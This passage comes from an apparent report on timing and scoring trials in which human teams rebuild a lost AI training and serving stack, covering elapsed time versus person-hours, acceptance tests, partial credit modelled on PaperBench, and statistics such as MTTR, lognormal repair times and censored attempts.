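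How to treat a wait depends on its cause. A real emergency might remove most of the 30 hours if the team queued because the trial had low priority on a shared cluster, but the wait belongs in the forecast if chips would be just as scarce in an emergency. If a team loses a day because nobody remembers who can grant access to the data store, that day should count as human work, since the delay results from missing knowledge. This resembles the military exception for fetching time that depends on the equipment's design.

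Reports on training runs also differ in which time they exclude. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) treats queueing as lost time when calculating a job's effective training time ratio, but *LayerCheck* does not. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day training run on 6,144 chips but gives its effective duration as 20.2 days, because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other purposes. Either duration is defensible if the report shows the excluded time.

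The computing clock should also separate useful training from lost time. The *Beam* run recovered from interruptions 103 times, with a median of 9.7 minutes until training resumed. If every recovery had taken that long, the total would have been about 17 hours, but 23 per cent of the run, more than four days, did not contribute to the finished model. Slow recoveries and repeated training steps may explain much of the difference. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) accounts for repeated steps by treating a run as recovered only when it starts training on new data again.

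If a team keeps office hours, 120 hours of work takes three weeks. From 9 a.m. on the first Monday to 5 p.m. on the third Friday is 440 hours, well beyond the MTD in the invented example. It is safer to record off-duty hours as a separate entry and include them in the elapsed time than to pause every clock overnight. The argument for pausing is that people would work in shifts after a real loss, but engineers often solve problems away from their desks, and a rested team may make fewer mistakes than one working nights.

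### Elapsed hours and person-hours

Elapsed time does not measure how much labour a rebuild needs. In the invented attempt, four people on duty throughout the 120 hours of human work would have used 480 person-hours. Eight people might have finished in 80 hours, but they would have used 640 person-hours, a third more. Doubling the team again might save very little time, because some steps have to be done in sequence.

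According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the priority for a critical mission may be to repair the equipment quickly, however many people that takes and however inefficiently they work. When downtime matters less, labour becomes the important measure. An organisation with a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) needs to measure elapsed time, but it also needs to measure person-hours to find out whether it has enough qualified people.

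Person-hours are harder to define, because engineers may spend hours watching a run that needs no attention. The military rule is to count standby time only if it keeps people from other productive work. That would include hours when an engineer has to sit at the screen, but not hours when the engineer is asleep with a phone switched on.

Teams cannot easily redefine elapsed time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) used it instead of counting training steps because competitors could have changed what a step meant. But elapsed time also includes delays unrelated to the method under test, such as those from a congested network.

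### The acceptance test and the time limit

The acceptance test determines when the clock stops, so someone outside the team should write it before the attempt begins. The team needs to know the required scores and speeds so that it can tell what to build, but it should not see the exact evaluation questions, because it could tune the model to them.

A demanding test takes more machine time but is harder to pass by accident. Mattson and colleagues set the quality targets for MLPerf close to the best results then available, partly because scores vary more between runs early in training. They put some targets slightly below published results so that sound runs would pass consistently. An evaluator could similarly set the target at the original model's score minus the permitted quality gap. That gap should be wider than the normal variation between training runs, or a good rebuild might fail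 by chance.

The time to reconstitute runs until the stack passes its tests, because the owner cannot rely on the stack before then. Stopping the clock at submission would be fairer to a team that has nothing to do during 48 hours of tests, so the evaluator should record that time too. In the invented attempt, the team submits the stack at 270 hours and it passes at 318. If the stack fails, the clock keeps running.

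The attempt also needs a time limit. Stopping at the MTD saves money and still shows the owner whether the team can rebuild the system in time, but a longer limit shows whether a late team needed two more days or two more months. *PaperBench* gave people a four-week window, but after the first week extended only the best of the three attempts at each paper. This saved expert time but revealed less about the slower attempts. An unfinished attempt shows only that the rebuild takes longer than the time spent, so the evaluator should not record the limit as a finishing time.

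A limit on elapsed time can also reduce the time people have to work. In the invented attempt, a 336-hour limit would have left the team only 68 hours for human work, after 100 hours in the queue and 168 hours of training and testing. The evaluator could extend the limit for waits that the trial caused, but not for waits that would also follow a real loss.

### Logging forbidden help

The ban on AI covers help from a working model, such as a new explanation. Code and documents that an AI wrote before the loss can still be part of the surviving materials. Many search engines and code editors now show AI answers even when nobody asks for them, so the evaluator should switch these features off beforehand where possible.

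Researchers check for disallowed help in several ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used attempts by skilled people whose screens and audio were recorded, and excluded attempts that involved disallowed AI tools. *PaperBench* let its human participants use AI assistants, so their times do not measure human reconstitution. But it banned certain websites and used a program to search the AI agents' logs for them. People reviewed the matches, then disqualified 10 of 646 runs and scored them zero.

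Disqualification is simple and discourages cheating, but it is a harsh penalty for one accidental AI answer in a rebuild that has taken weeks. It also gives engineers a reason to hide mistakes. The alternative is to log every use of AI, including the time, the tool, the question and what the engineer did with the answer. The team can then discard the resulting code and rewrite it, with the extra hours counted on the human clock. The evaluator should still report the attempt as assisted, separately from unaided ones, because the engineer cannot forget a useful hint.

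### False finishes and rework

Mattson and colleagues note that some techniques for faster training, such as using less precise numbers, can reduce a model's accuracy in ways that appear only late in training. A team rebuilding a stack under time pressure could adopt one of these techniques, pass a short, weak test, and discover the loss of accuracy only after a full run.

A small test may never use the restart software. At the *Beam* run's rate of interruptions per chip, a 48-hour test on 64 chips would average only 0.1 interruptions. This assumes interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, which may not hold for software faults. The evaluator can borrow the military method and disconnect a machine during the test, without telling the team when or which one.

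Rework can cost far more elapsed time than human work. In a variation on the invented attempt, the stack passes a weak test at hour 270, because the test checks only that the model answers requests. The 48-hour acceptance tests then show that the rebuilt data software has been discarding useful text. People correct the software in 10 hours, train the model again for 120, and repeat the tests. The stack passes at hour

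270 + 48 + 10 + 120 + 48 = 496.

Human work has risen only from 120 to 130 hours, still within the 168-hour objective, but the rebuild has exceeded the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) by 160 hours. An evaluator who relied on the weak test would have reported 270 hours.

The military rule is to retest a corrected part and any other parts the correction affects. In an AI stack, a change to the serving software may need only new serving tests, but a change to the data software affects the model itself, so the team in the invented variation had to train it again.

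Some faults will appear only after the rebuilt stack has passed even a strong test. The evaluator should therefore set an observation period, such as 30 days, and reopen the attempt if a fault in the rebuilt stack appears within it. If each fault were instead treated as a new repair with its own clock, as a maintenance engineer would treat it, a team could shorten its rebuild time by leaving difficult work until later. The evaluator should add the extra work, retraining and testing to the original clocks, along with any days when the stack gave users wrong answers unnoticed, but not the days when it served them properly. The first passing time should be published beside the corrected one, since the difference shows how much the test missed.

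Military practice is more lenient here. When poor design or procedures cause an error, the Department of Defense's standard counts the lost time until the contractor corrects the problem, then deletes the time the correction saves. This is fair to a contractor whose product has improved, but in a rebuild it would remove hours that people needed, and would probably need again if the correction existed only in the stack they had just lost.

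The log should also include work that the team replaced before submission. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* counts runs that an agent first relied on and later replaced with corrected ones. In one attempt at a paper, the agent recorded 71 runs and replaced 11. In each of two other attempts at the same paper, it recorded 12 runs and replaced none. With this detail, an evaluator could distinguish a team that worked slowly from one that built part of the stack twice.

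## Giving partial credit for rebuilt components

Suppose two teams run out of time in a rebuild trial. One has trained a good model and needs another day to repair the serving software, while the other has not managed to start a training run. If the evaluator records only a pass or a fail, both teams fail, and the stack's owner doesn't learn which parts people can still build. Few organisations can afford many attempts at a whole stack, so they should learn as much as possible from each one.

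To give partial credit, the evaluator divides the stack into components, tests each separately, and calculates a score from the ones that pass. But users need the whole service, so a team can earn a high score without having rebuilt anything they can use.

### Component times and the critical path

In the invented example, the 120 hours of human work cover six parts, counting the integration of the data pipeline with the trainer (the training software) as one. The inference server is the serving software, and deployment makes it available to users. The reference hours are estimates of how long a competent team needs for each part, though real teams' times will differ.

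| Part | Reference hours | Can start after | Finishes at hour | Spare hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 40 | The start | 40 | 50 |
| Trainer | 90 | The start | 90 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 20 | The start | 20 | 100 |
| Inference server | 60 | The start | 60 | 30 |
| Deployment | 30 | Inference server | 90 | 30 |
| Integration | 30 | Data pipeline and trainer | 120 | 0 |

The parts add up to 270 hours of work. (The stack in the earlier timing example was also ready for testing after 270 hours, but that is a coincidence.) The human work takes only 120 hours because separate sub-teams work in parallel. To find this figure, a planner calculates when each part can finish:

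finishing time = the part's own hours + the latest finishing time among the parts it depends on.

Integration finishes at max(40, 90) + 30 = 120 hours, and deployment finishes at 60 + 30 = 90 hours. The longest chain, from the trainer through integration, is the critical path.

Halving the server's time from 60 to 30 hours would not shorten the human work, but each hour of delay on the trainer would lengthen it by an hour. Speeding up the trainer helps only until another chain becomes the longest. If the trainer took 45 hours instead of 90, integration would finish at hour 75 and deployment would finish last, at hour 90. Cutting 45 hours from the trainer would therefore shorten the human work as a whole by only 30 hours.

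The spare hours in the table are how long a part can be delayed before the human work takes longer. The server and deployment share the same 30 hours, so if the server is 30 hours late, deployment has no spare time. A longer delay to either might still not harm the owner, because nobody needs the server until the model finishes training at hour 270, and people could complete the work during the queue and the training run. The human clock would then show more than 120 hours, but the stack would be ready for testing at the same time as before.

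Ordinary recovery planning also separates the time to restore a component from the time to restore a whole service. The RTOs at Ohio State University, for example, leave out the time to restore the network or the central login system. Suppose the login system has an RTO of 12 hours and an application has one of 24. If staff cannot begin on the application until they can log in, users may wait 36 hours even though both systems meet their RTOs, compared with 24 hours if staff can restore the two at once. An evaluator therefore needs to know which parts depend on which, as well as how long each one takes.

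### Weighting the components

The simplest scores count the components that have passed their tests. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if component *i* has passed and 0 if it has not, and let there be *n* components. With equal weights, the credit is

*C* = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/*n*.

Equal weights need no estimates, but a team gets as much credit for the 20-hour evaluation software as for the 90-hour trainer. Weighting by reference hours, *h*ᵢ, corrects this:

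*C* = (*h*₁*c*₁ + … + *h*ₙ*c*ₙ)/(*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ).

A part can take a long time and matter little, however. The owner can instead choose a weight *w*ᵢ for the importance of each part, with all the weights adding up to 1:

*C* = *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

At hour 100 of the invented attempt, the team has finished everything except integration. It still has no trained model, but it scores 5/6, or 83 per cent, with equal weights and 240/270, or 89 per cent, when components are weighted by reference hours. The score would be 65 per cent if the owner had weighted the components by importance: 0.35 for integration, 0.25 for the trainer, 0.15 for the data pipeline, 0.10 each for evaluation and the server, and 0.05 for deployment.

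None of these figures measures how close the team is to a working stack. Only 31 per cent of the attempt's 318 hours have passed, and most of the rest will go to queueing, training and testing.

The choice of weights can also change which of two teams scores higher. In another invented example, two teams stop early. The training team has finished the data pipeline and the trainer, and the serving team has finished evaluation, the server and deployment.

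| Attempt | Equal weights | Reference hours | Importance weights | Human work left on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team at hour 100 | 83% | 89% | 65% | 20 hours |
| Training team | 33% | 48% | 40% | 90 hours |
| Serving team | 50% | 41% | 25% | 120 hours |

The serving team is ahead when all components count equally, but behind on the other two scores. It also has more work left, because it has not begun the trainer. An owner who wants to know how soon people could finish will learn more from the work left on the critical path than from any of the percentages, although it depends on the same estimates of hours.

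If the evaluator wants finer scores, it is safer to divide a component into smaller tests than to give credit for time spent on unfinished parts, because a team can spend 90 hours on a trainer that never runs. The original team, for example, has spent 10 of the planned 30 hours on integration. Giving it a third of the credit for that part would raise its score by reference hours from 89 to 93 per cent, even though the integration is unfinished.

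### Measuring restored function over time

The schemes above describe one moment, but engineers who study how power grids and other infrastructure recover from disasters often plot performance over time and measure the area under the curve. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the method to Bruneau and colleagues, who in 2003 calculated the loss of resilience as the area of a triangle, formed when performance drops at once and then recovers in a straight line. If a system loses all its function and recovers steadily over 100 hours, the triangle's area equals 50 hours without any service.

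Area measures are still common, according to the review *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026). Engineers usually call the plots "resilience curves", but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis normally shows performance.

For a rebuild, let *Q*(*t*) be the share of normal function available at time *t*, from 0 to 1, and let *T* be a period that the evaluator fixes in advance. The score is the average function over that period:

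*A* = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *Q*(*t*) d*t*.

The lost function is the area above the curve, *T*(1 − *A*), expressed in hours of full outage. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) also uses a fixed period and interprets this area as "aggregate harm".

The score depends on what counts as function. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) plots two curves for the same power outage, one for the grid's components and one for its customers. For the invented rebuild, two such curves give very different scores. The component curve rises by a sixth each time the team finishes one of the six parts, and its average height over the 336-hour maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is 79 per cent. The user curve stays at zero until the stack passes its tests at hour 318, so its average height is 18/336, or 5 per cent.

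The users' curve is the better measure of harm, and it can show that one component is useful before the rest are ready. Suppose an older model has survived but the software to serve it has not, and that this model can provide half the normal function. Once the team has finished the server and deployment at hour 90, users have half a service for 228 hours and a full one for the last 18. The score becomes

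(0.5 × 228 + 18)/336 = 39 per cent.

Halving the server's time does help in this case. The half service would start at hour 60 instead of 90, which would raise the score to 44 per cent, but the full service would return no sooner.

An evaluator could make the average look much better by extending the period. With no older model, the same attempt averages 5 per cent over 336 hours and 53 per cent over 672. The lost function is 318 hours in both cases, so it is safer to publish than the average.

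An area also doesn't show the order of events, so a team that provided half a service throughout would score the same as one that provided no service for half the period and full service afterwards. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) groups the usual summaries of a curve by magnitude, duration, area and rate of change. So an evaluator could report the lost function along with when users first got some service back and when they got all of it back. A curve from one trial describes only that trial. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that several curves, from different events, give a better picture of a system's general capacity to cope.

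### How PaperBench scores partial replications

Researchers who test AI agents on scientific work also have to score unfinished attempts. Replicating a paper takes days, and most attempts fail at some point. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of structured scoring, describes how *PaperBench* replaced the usual pass-or-fail score with partial credit.

*PaperBench* uses 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The benchmark's developers worked with an author of each paper to write a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the team has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide it into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Together, the trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements.

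Each requirement at the bottom of the tree scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Every requirement above that level scores the weighted average of the requirements directly below it, up to the top of the tree. For example, a requirement scores 75 per cent if it has one part with a weight of 3 that passes and another with a weight of 1 that fails. The weights reflect how important each part is to the paper, not how hard it is to write.

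The final requirements check whether the submission contains correct code, whether that code has run, and whether its results match the paper's. A rebuilt trainer could be graded in a similar way, with some credit for the written code, more for a completed training run, and the rest for a model that reaches the expected score. By a count of the published trees, about 7 per cent of the final requirements concern results, but their share of the score depends on the weights.

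The difference between writing code and getting results is large for people too. In *PaperBench*, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted a few of the papers. On three papers, the best attempt at each averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work. These attempts scored 72.4 per cent on requirements for writing code, 20.4 per cent for running it and 8.9 per cent for matching results. The figures come from a handful of people who could use AI assistants, so they cannot predict how a rebuild team would score, but they suggest that a team could earn most of its credit from code that nobody has shown to work.

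Results from a cheaper version of the benchmark, which scores only the code, confirm that code scores predict performance on the rest only weakly. For one AI model, the correlation between the code-only score and the full score was 0.48, so the code-only score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score.

### How reliable the graders were

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so *PaperBench* uses a language model as its judge. Its developers tested the judge on partial replications of five papers that people had already graded. The judge they chose had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. An F1 score is high only if the judge passes most of the requirements that the human graders passed and few others.

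The judge was most reliable on results, with an F1 score of 0.94, and least reliable on code, with 0.72. That is a problem for partial credit because unfinished attempts earn most of it for code. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but a judge that tended to approve plausible code would raise every unfinished attempt's score. The test also treated the experts' marks as correct, so it could not measure how often two experts would disagree.

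An organisation could use an AI judge in a rebuild trial without breaking the ban on AI help, as long as the team saw the judge's comments only after the attempt was over. *MLReplicate* (2026), a newer replication benchmark, combines automatic and human expert grading to avoid relying too heavily on language models. An organisation would have only a few rebuild attempts to grade, so people could check every component and use the AI judge as a second opinion.

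Changing the judge makes scores harder to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, used a newer model to grade the same 20 papers, at a cost of about $832 for a full set. Their best system averaged 33.7 per cent, against 21.0 per cent for the best agent in the original benchmark's main test. Much of the rise may be real, but some could come from the new judge. An evaluator who changed judges between rounds would need the new one to regrade some old submissions.

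### High partial scores and few complete successes

The most direct successor is *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, antenna design and robotics. Its score is also a weighted sum of separate requirements, and an agent with a missing item loses credit only for the requirements that depend on it. The paper reports both the average partial score and the share of tasks on which an agent scores more than 90 per cent.

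The best of the ten AI systems had an average partial score of 59 per cent but passed the 90 per cent mark on only 13 of the 93 tasks (14 per cent). On 71 of the tasks, no system passed it. Most of the points that agents lost were in validation, where they had to show that their results supported the paper's claim. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80 per cent for both building and running the scientific model, but only 53 of these attempts passed the 90 per cent mark overall.

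In one attempt to reproduce an optical device, an agent scored 83.6 per cent for building the model, the highest of the agents compared, but one of its main simulations returned values that were not numbers. Another agent got full marks for running the same experiment but 41.9 per cent for validation.

These results come from AI agents working on other kinds of science, and people may fail in different places. Still, an owner should expect the same pattern when scoring the components of an AI stack, because a mistake in one component can pass that component's own test and surface only when the components work together.

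### Keeping easy parts from inflating the score

A team that expects to run out of time can raise its credit by choosing components that are quick to rebuild. With equal weights, the serving team in the invented comparison gained half the available credit without working on the trainer. Weighting by reference hours reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because 110 of the 270 hours are for work unrelated to training a model.

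A gate limits the credit a team can earn until it passes one essential test. In the invented example, the test could be a short training run in which the rebuilt trainer reads the rebuilt data and produces a small working model. If *k* is the limit, the score is

*C* after the team passes the gate, and the smaller of *C* and *k* before.

With a limit of 50 per cent, the original team scores 50 per cent at hour 100 instead of 83 or 89. Setting the limit to zero would return the score to a single pass or fail. Any other value is a judgement call, but it keeps readers from mistaking a collection of parts for a nearly finished stack.

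*PaperBench* applies a stricter rule to part of its score. A submission without a script to run the whole replication gets zero for every requirement about running code or matching results, however good its code is. The benchmark also runs the script on a fresh machine, so agents cannot earn credit for results they typed in by hand. *PAPERBENCHX* similarly deletes the agent's earlier output and grades only what a new run produces. Rebuilt components should also have to pass on blank machines, so that a trainer gets no credit if it works only because an engineer left a file on one computer.

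A gate can also follow the dependencies between parts, so that deployment, for instance, would earn nothing until the server had passed. *PaperBench* acknowledges that its trees order the requirements roughly by dependency but do not record exactly which ones each requirement needs, and it suggests dependency graphs as an improvement. For an AI stack, the planner has to draw such a graph anyway to find the critical path. Gating on dependencies would not lower the original team's score at hour 100, though, because every part that integration depends on is complete.

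### Choosing the weights

No single set of weights is correct. *PaperBench* accepts that many other versions of its trees would be equally valid, even though each tree took weeks to write. Reference hours are less objective than they look, because somebody has to estimate them or take them from an earlier attempt, and the team in that attempt may have been unusually good at one component.

An organisation should fix the weights before an attempt and keep them for later ones. If it changed them after seeing the results, it could make almost any attempt look like progress. The owner and some engineers outside the rebuild team can set the weights together, as the benchmark's developers and the papers' authors did. The team should know which components it has to rebuild, but it does not need to know their weights, and keeping these secret makes it harder for the team to choose work based on how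 much it adds to the score.

Fixed weights let other people reuse a scoring scheme. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), for example, uses the *PaperBench* requirements to compare ways of documenting research. But it lets its baseline use the original authors' code, which *PaperBench* forbids, so the two sets of scores measure different tasks even though the weights are the same. Partial credit for rebuilding an AI stack likewise needs to be reported with a description of what survived.

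The evaluator can also recalculate the score with other reasonable weights and publish the range. For the original team at hour 100, the three sets of weights give scores of 65 to 89 per cent. If changing the weights reverses the order of two teams, as it does for the training and serving teams, the evaluator should not rank those teams by credit.

### Giving integration enough weight

Integration is easy to leave out of the score because it is not a separate item. The examples of system components in Swanson and colleagues include servers, operating systems and applications. An evaluator who listed the components of an AI stack this way would count five parts instead of six. At hour 100, the invented team would then score 100 per cent without having shown that its trainer could read its data.

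Adding integration as a sixth part helps, but it accounts for only 30 of the 270 reference hours, or 11 per cent. The evaluator could give it a higher importance weight. They could also treat the credit for the data pipeline and the trainer as provisional until the two work together. By reference hours, the original team at hour 100 would have 41 per cent confirmed and 48 per cent provisional. If integration then showed that the data pipeline was discarding useful text, the evaluator would withdraw the credit for its 40 hours, and the total would fall from 89 to 74 per cent. Allowing the score to fall may discourage the team, but it makes the score more accurate.

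Integration tests also need checking, because few teams get far enough to expose their faults. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found this problem in CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results from its published code. Weaker agents often failed because they could not resolve conflicts between software versions. Researchers discovered that some questions allowed shortcuts or had correct answers marked wrong only after better agents got past that stage. A faulty integration test could likewise go unnoticed for years and then wrongly fail the first team to reach it.

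*PAPERBENCHX* guarded against this by scoring successful, partly successful and invalid attempts before accepting a task. An organisation can do much the same while its original stack still works, by running every test on the stack and then on a copy with a deliberate fault, such as a data pipeline that delivers text in the wrong format. The original should pass, and the faulty copy should lose credit only for the affected parts.

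Trials of single components leave out most of the integration work. *NatureBench* (2026) mentions tests that hide progressively more of a paper's code before AI agents try to recover its experiments. An organisation could easily adapt this by removing only the trainer and timing a team that rebuilds it. But the team could see from the surviving data pipeline what format the trainer has to read. A team that had lost both would have to agree on a format and test it, so adding up the times from separate trials would underestimate the time needed for a full rebuild.

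### Reporting credit beside the result

Whatever the weights, the evaluator should report whether the whole stack passed its test beside the partial credit. For the invented attempt at hour 100, a fair report would give the following:

- Whole stack: not passed, no trained model
- Parts passed: five of six, with integration unfinished
- Credit: 89 per cent by reference hours, of which 48 points are provisional
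- Human work left on the critical path: 20 hours, if the estimates hold

The credit should not be used to predict a finishing time. Dividing 100 hours by 0.89 gives a finish at about hour 113, but in the invented attempt, integration lasts until hour 120 and the stack does not pass its tests until hour 318.

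## Summarising rebuild times and testing them against a target

Once several teams have attempted the same rebuild, an evaluator has to summarise their times to tell the stack's owner how long a rebuild takes and whether people could finish one within the objective. A maintenance engineer would report the mean time to repair (MTTR), but a single very long repair can make the mean unrepresentative. If nine repairs take one hour each and a tenth takes 41, the mean is five hours, although no repair took close to that. An attempt that never finished is a worse problem, because it has no repair time to include.

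### How often the MTTR hides a real improvement

Engineers who run online services have criticised the MTTR for years, using far more data than anyone is likely to collect on rebuilds. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, tested whether the MTTR would reveal an improvement that was known to exist. He used records of incidents (outages and other faults that somebody has to resolve) from three companies. The records covered 798 incidents at Company A, 350 at Company B and 2,186 at Company C (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). In 2019 alone, the three companies had 173, 103 and 609 incidents respectively.

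Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random draws from the data. In each run, he put incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10 per cent, and compared the two means. Benninghoff (2024) quotes the results in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*. The group with shortened incidents still had the longer MTTR in 38 per cent of runs for Company A, 40 per cent for Company B and 20 per cent for Company C. MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes in only 49, 50 and 64 per cent of runs respectively. The MTTR also differed between the groups when Davidovič shortened no incidents.

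Courtney Nash found much the same in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of nearly 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) explains that her team repeated the simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the improved group's MTTR looked longer about a third of the time. This happens because a few very long incidents largely determine the mean. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that companies resolved 53 per cent of the incidents in the database's 2021 edition within two hours, but a few lasted much longer.

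Nash also objects that durations are imprecise, because somebody has to decide when an incident began and ended, and that they are a poor guide to harm. Her team found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One company's figures looked terrible for a quarter because of a 116-hour incident, but its staff had only been updating logs and were not very worried. Verica, the company behind the database, recommends that people stop using MTTR altogether.

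The most pessimistic view comes from *MTTR* (2024), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures. It argues that incident durations follow a power law, in which extremely long incidents are rare but common enough to account for most of the total downtime. The post illustrates this with made-up data in which every month has 25 incidents from the same distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes. In the first year, the monthly MTTR is below five minutes for two months, jumps to about 12, falls again for several months, and rises sharply in December. A manager would probably see a setback, a recovery and a second setback, although the distribution had not changed. The post offers no evidence that real durations follow a power law, and suggests that readers check whether long incidents cause most of their own downtime.

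### How many incidents would be enough

Benninghoff accepts that the mean is misleading but rejects the claim that durations are useless. Benninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration* instead uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. A single extreme value affects it much less than it affects the mean. The ten repairs above have a geometric mean of about 1.4 hours and a mean of five.

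Benninghoff simulated incidents with a median duration of 70 minutes. Of these, 5 per cent lasted less than nine minutes and 5 per cent lasted more than about nine hours. He then shortened the incidents in one group and counted how often a standard statistical test detected the change.

| Reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
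| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

At about 100 incidents a year, one company would need 80 years of records to detect a 10 per cent reduction, but 80 companies could supply the same data in a year. Benninghoff concludes that durations are most useful for comparing many organisations, and that a single organisation can use them only to detect large changes. This result depends on his simulation's assumption that durations follow a lognormal distribution. If the blog post's claim about power laws is correct, the required samples could be larger.

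Both sides of this argument have data on hundreds of incidents. But a company that could run only six rebuild attempts would have fewer observations than Company B recorded in an average month of 2019.

### The outage that users experience

Brooker, in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives a different reason to distrust the MTTR. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that an operator counts each outage once, while users are more likely to run into a long outage than a short one. Suppose a service has one outage of an hour and another of nine hours. The operator's mean is five hours. If users arrive at a steady rate, nine out of ten of those who find the service down will have met the longer outage, so the average length of the outage they meet is

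(1 × 1 + 9 × 9)/(1 + 9) = 8.2 hours.

The mean outage length that users experience is weighted by duration, so for a random duration *X* it equals the mean of *X*² divided by the mean of *X*. In Brooker's example, the median recovery time is 30 minutes and one recovery in a hundred takes ten hours or more. The MTTR is just over an hour, but users experience a mean of about six hours. The formula in Brooker's post has an extra 2 in the denominator and gives about three hours. That is the average time a user still has to wait after arriving partway through an outage.

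Brooker dislikes trimmed means because they leave out the most extreme values, including the longest recoveries, which users are most likely to encounter.

### Which criticisms apply to a planned rebuild

Much of the criticism of MTTR is that it averages incidents that have little in common. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* and Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves as a Useful Security Metric* both trace the measure to factories, where the same part of a production line broke repeatedly and took a predictable time to fix. A planned rebuild is closer to a factory repair than to an online service incident in that every team gets the same stack, surviving materials and acceptance test. But each team is solving the problem for the first time, so there is no reason to expect consistent times.

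The objection that start and end times are imprecise mostly does not apply to rebuilds, because the timing protocol defines both in advance. The finding about severity also matters less, because rebuilds of the same stack to the same standard differ mainly in how long the owner waits, whereas incidents of equal length can do very different amounts of harm.

Skewed times remain a problem, and the small number of attempts makes it worse, because one extreme value shifts a mean of six attempts more than a mean of 600 incidents. Brooker's weighting does not apply directly to trial attempts, since no users are waiting for the result, but his warning about trimming does. The blog's later post, *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), analyses incidents at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, after removing those related to billing. The removed incidents included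 the four longest, which lasted 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. Removing them was reasonable because a billing problem is a different kind of event from a network failure. But a rebuild attempt that takes five times as long as the others is still an attempt at the same task, and an evaluator who removed it would be discarding evidence that people sometimes get stuck.

De Vesine and Luck (2025), in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, warn that using MTTR to judge success for rare events leads to false conclusions and perverse incentives. In a rebuild trial, for example, a manager could lower the mean time of finished attempts by cancelling a slow one shortly before it finished.

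### Lognormal times

Engineers often describe repair times with the lognormal distribution, which has a single peak at fairly short times and a long tail to the right. A time *t* is lognormal if its logarithm, ln *t*, follows the familiar bell curve. If that curve has mean *θ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

median = e^*θ* and mean = e^(*θ* + *σ*²/2).

The mean is always larger than the median, and the gap grows quickly with *σ*. In Benninghoff's simulation, *θ* is 4.25 and *σ* is 1.25, so the median is 70 minutes and the mean is 153. About 73 per cent of the simulated incidents are shorter than the mean.

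Times tend towards a lognormal distribution when delays multiply instead of adding up. A team that misunderstands how the data pipeline numbers its files might take twice as long over every later step that reads those files, and another misunderstanding could double some of those steps again. A lognormal distribution is therefore plausible for rebuild times, but nobody appears to have timed enough rebuilds to check.

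Military engineers are cautious about assuming that repair times are lognormal, even for ordinary equipment. *Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, from the British Applied R&M (reliability and maintainability) Manual for Defence Systems, says the lognormal distribution describes repair times well in many situations, but advises engineers to test the fit for equipment with many electronic parts or extensive built-in diagnostics.

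### Six invented attempts, one of them unfinished

In the invented example, six teams now attempt the rebuild separately, including the one that needed 120 hours of human work. Four others finish after 80, 100, 160 and 400 hours. The sixth is still working at hour 500, when the evaluator ends its attempt. Statisticians call the sixth team's time censored, because it gives only a lower limit on how long the team would have needed.

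The evaluator could summarise these attempts in several ways:

| Summary | Result in hours |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five finished attempts | 172 |
| Geometric mean of the five finished attempts | 144 |
| Median of all six attempts | Between 120 and 160 |
| Mean of all six, counting time up to hour 500 only | 227 |

Four teams met the 168-hour rebuild objective comfortably and two missed it by a wide margin, but the mean of 172 hours wrongly suggests that a typical team narrowly misses it. The mean also covers only finished attempts, so it leaves out the slowest team. If the evaluator had ended the 400-hour attempt at hour 390, the mean would have fallen to 115 hours, although the teams had performed no better.

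The median can include the unfinished attempt because it depends only on the middle two times once the attempts are ranked. Those times were 120 and 160 hours, so the median lies between them however long the last team would have needed. A statistician might follow convention and report the midpoint, 140 hours, but reporting the range is more honest with so few attempts. However, the median would be the same if the two slowest teams had finished at hour 165, so it does not show how badly a rebuild can go.

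The mean up to a limit is (80 + 100 + 120 + 160 + 400 + 500)/6 = 227 hours. It is useful for budgeting because it estimates the average hours of human work an organisation would use if it stopped every unfinished rebuild at hour 500. The mean time to finish is higher by an unknown amount.

### Estimating the share of teams still working

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way of handling unfinished observations, estimates the share of teams that would still be working at each time. At every finish, the evaluator multiplies the current share by the fraction of the active teams that did not finish:

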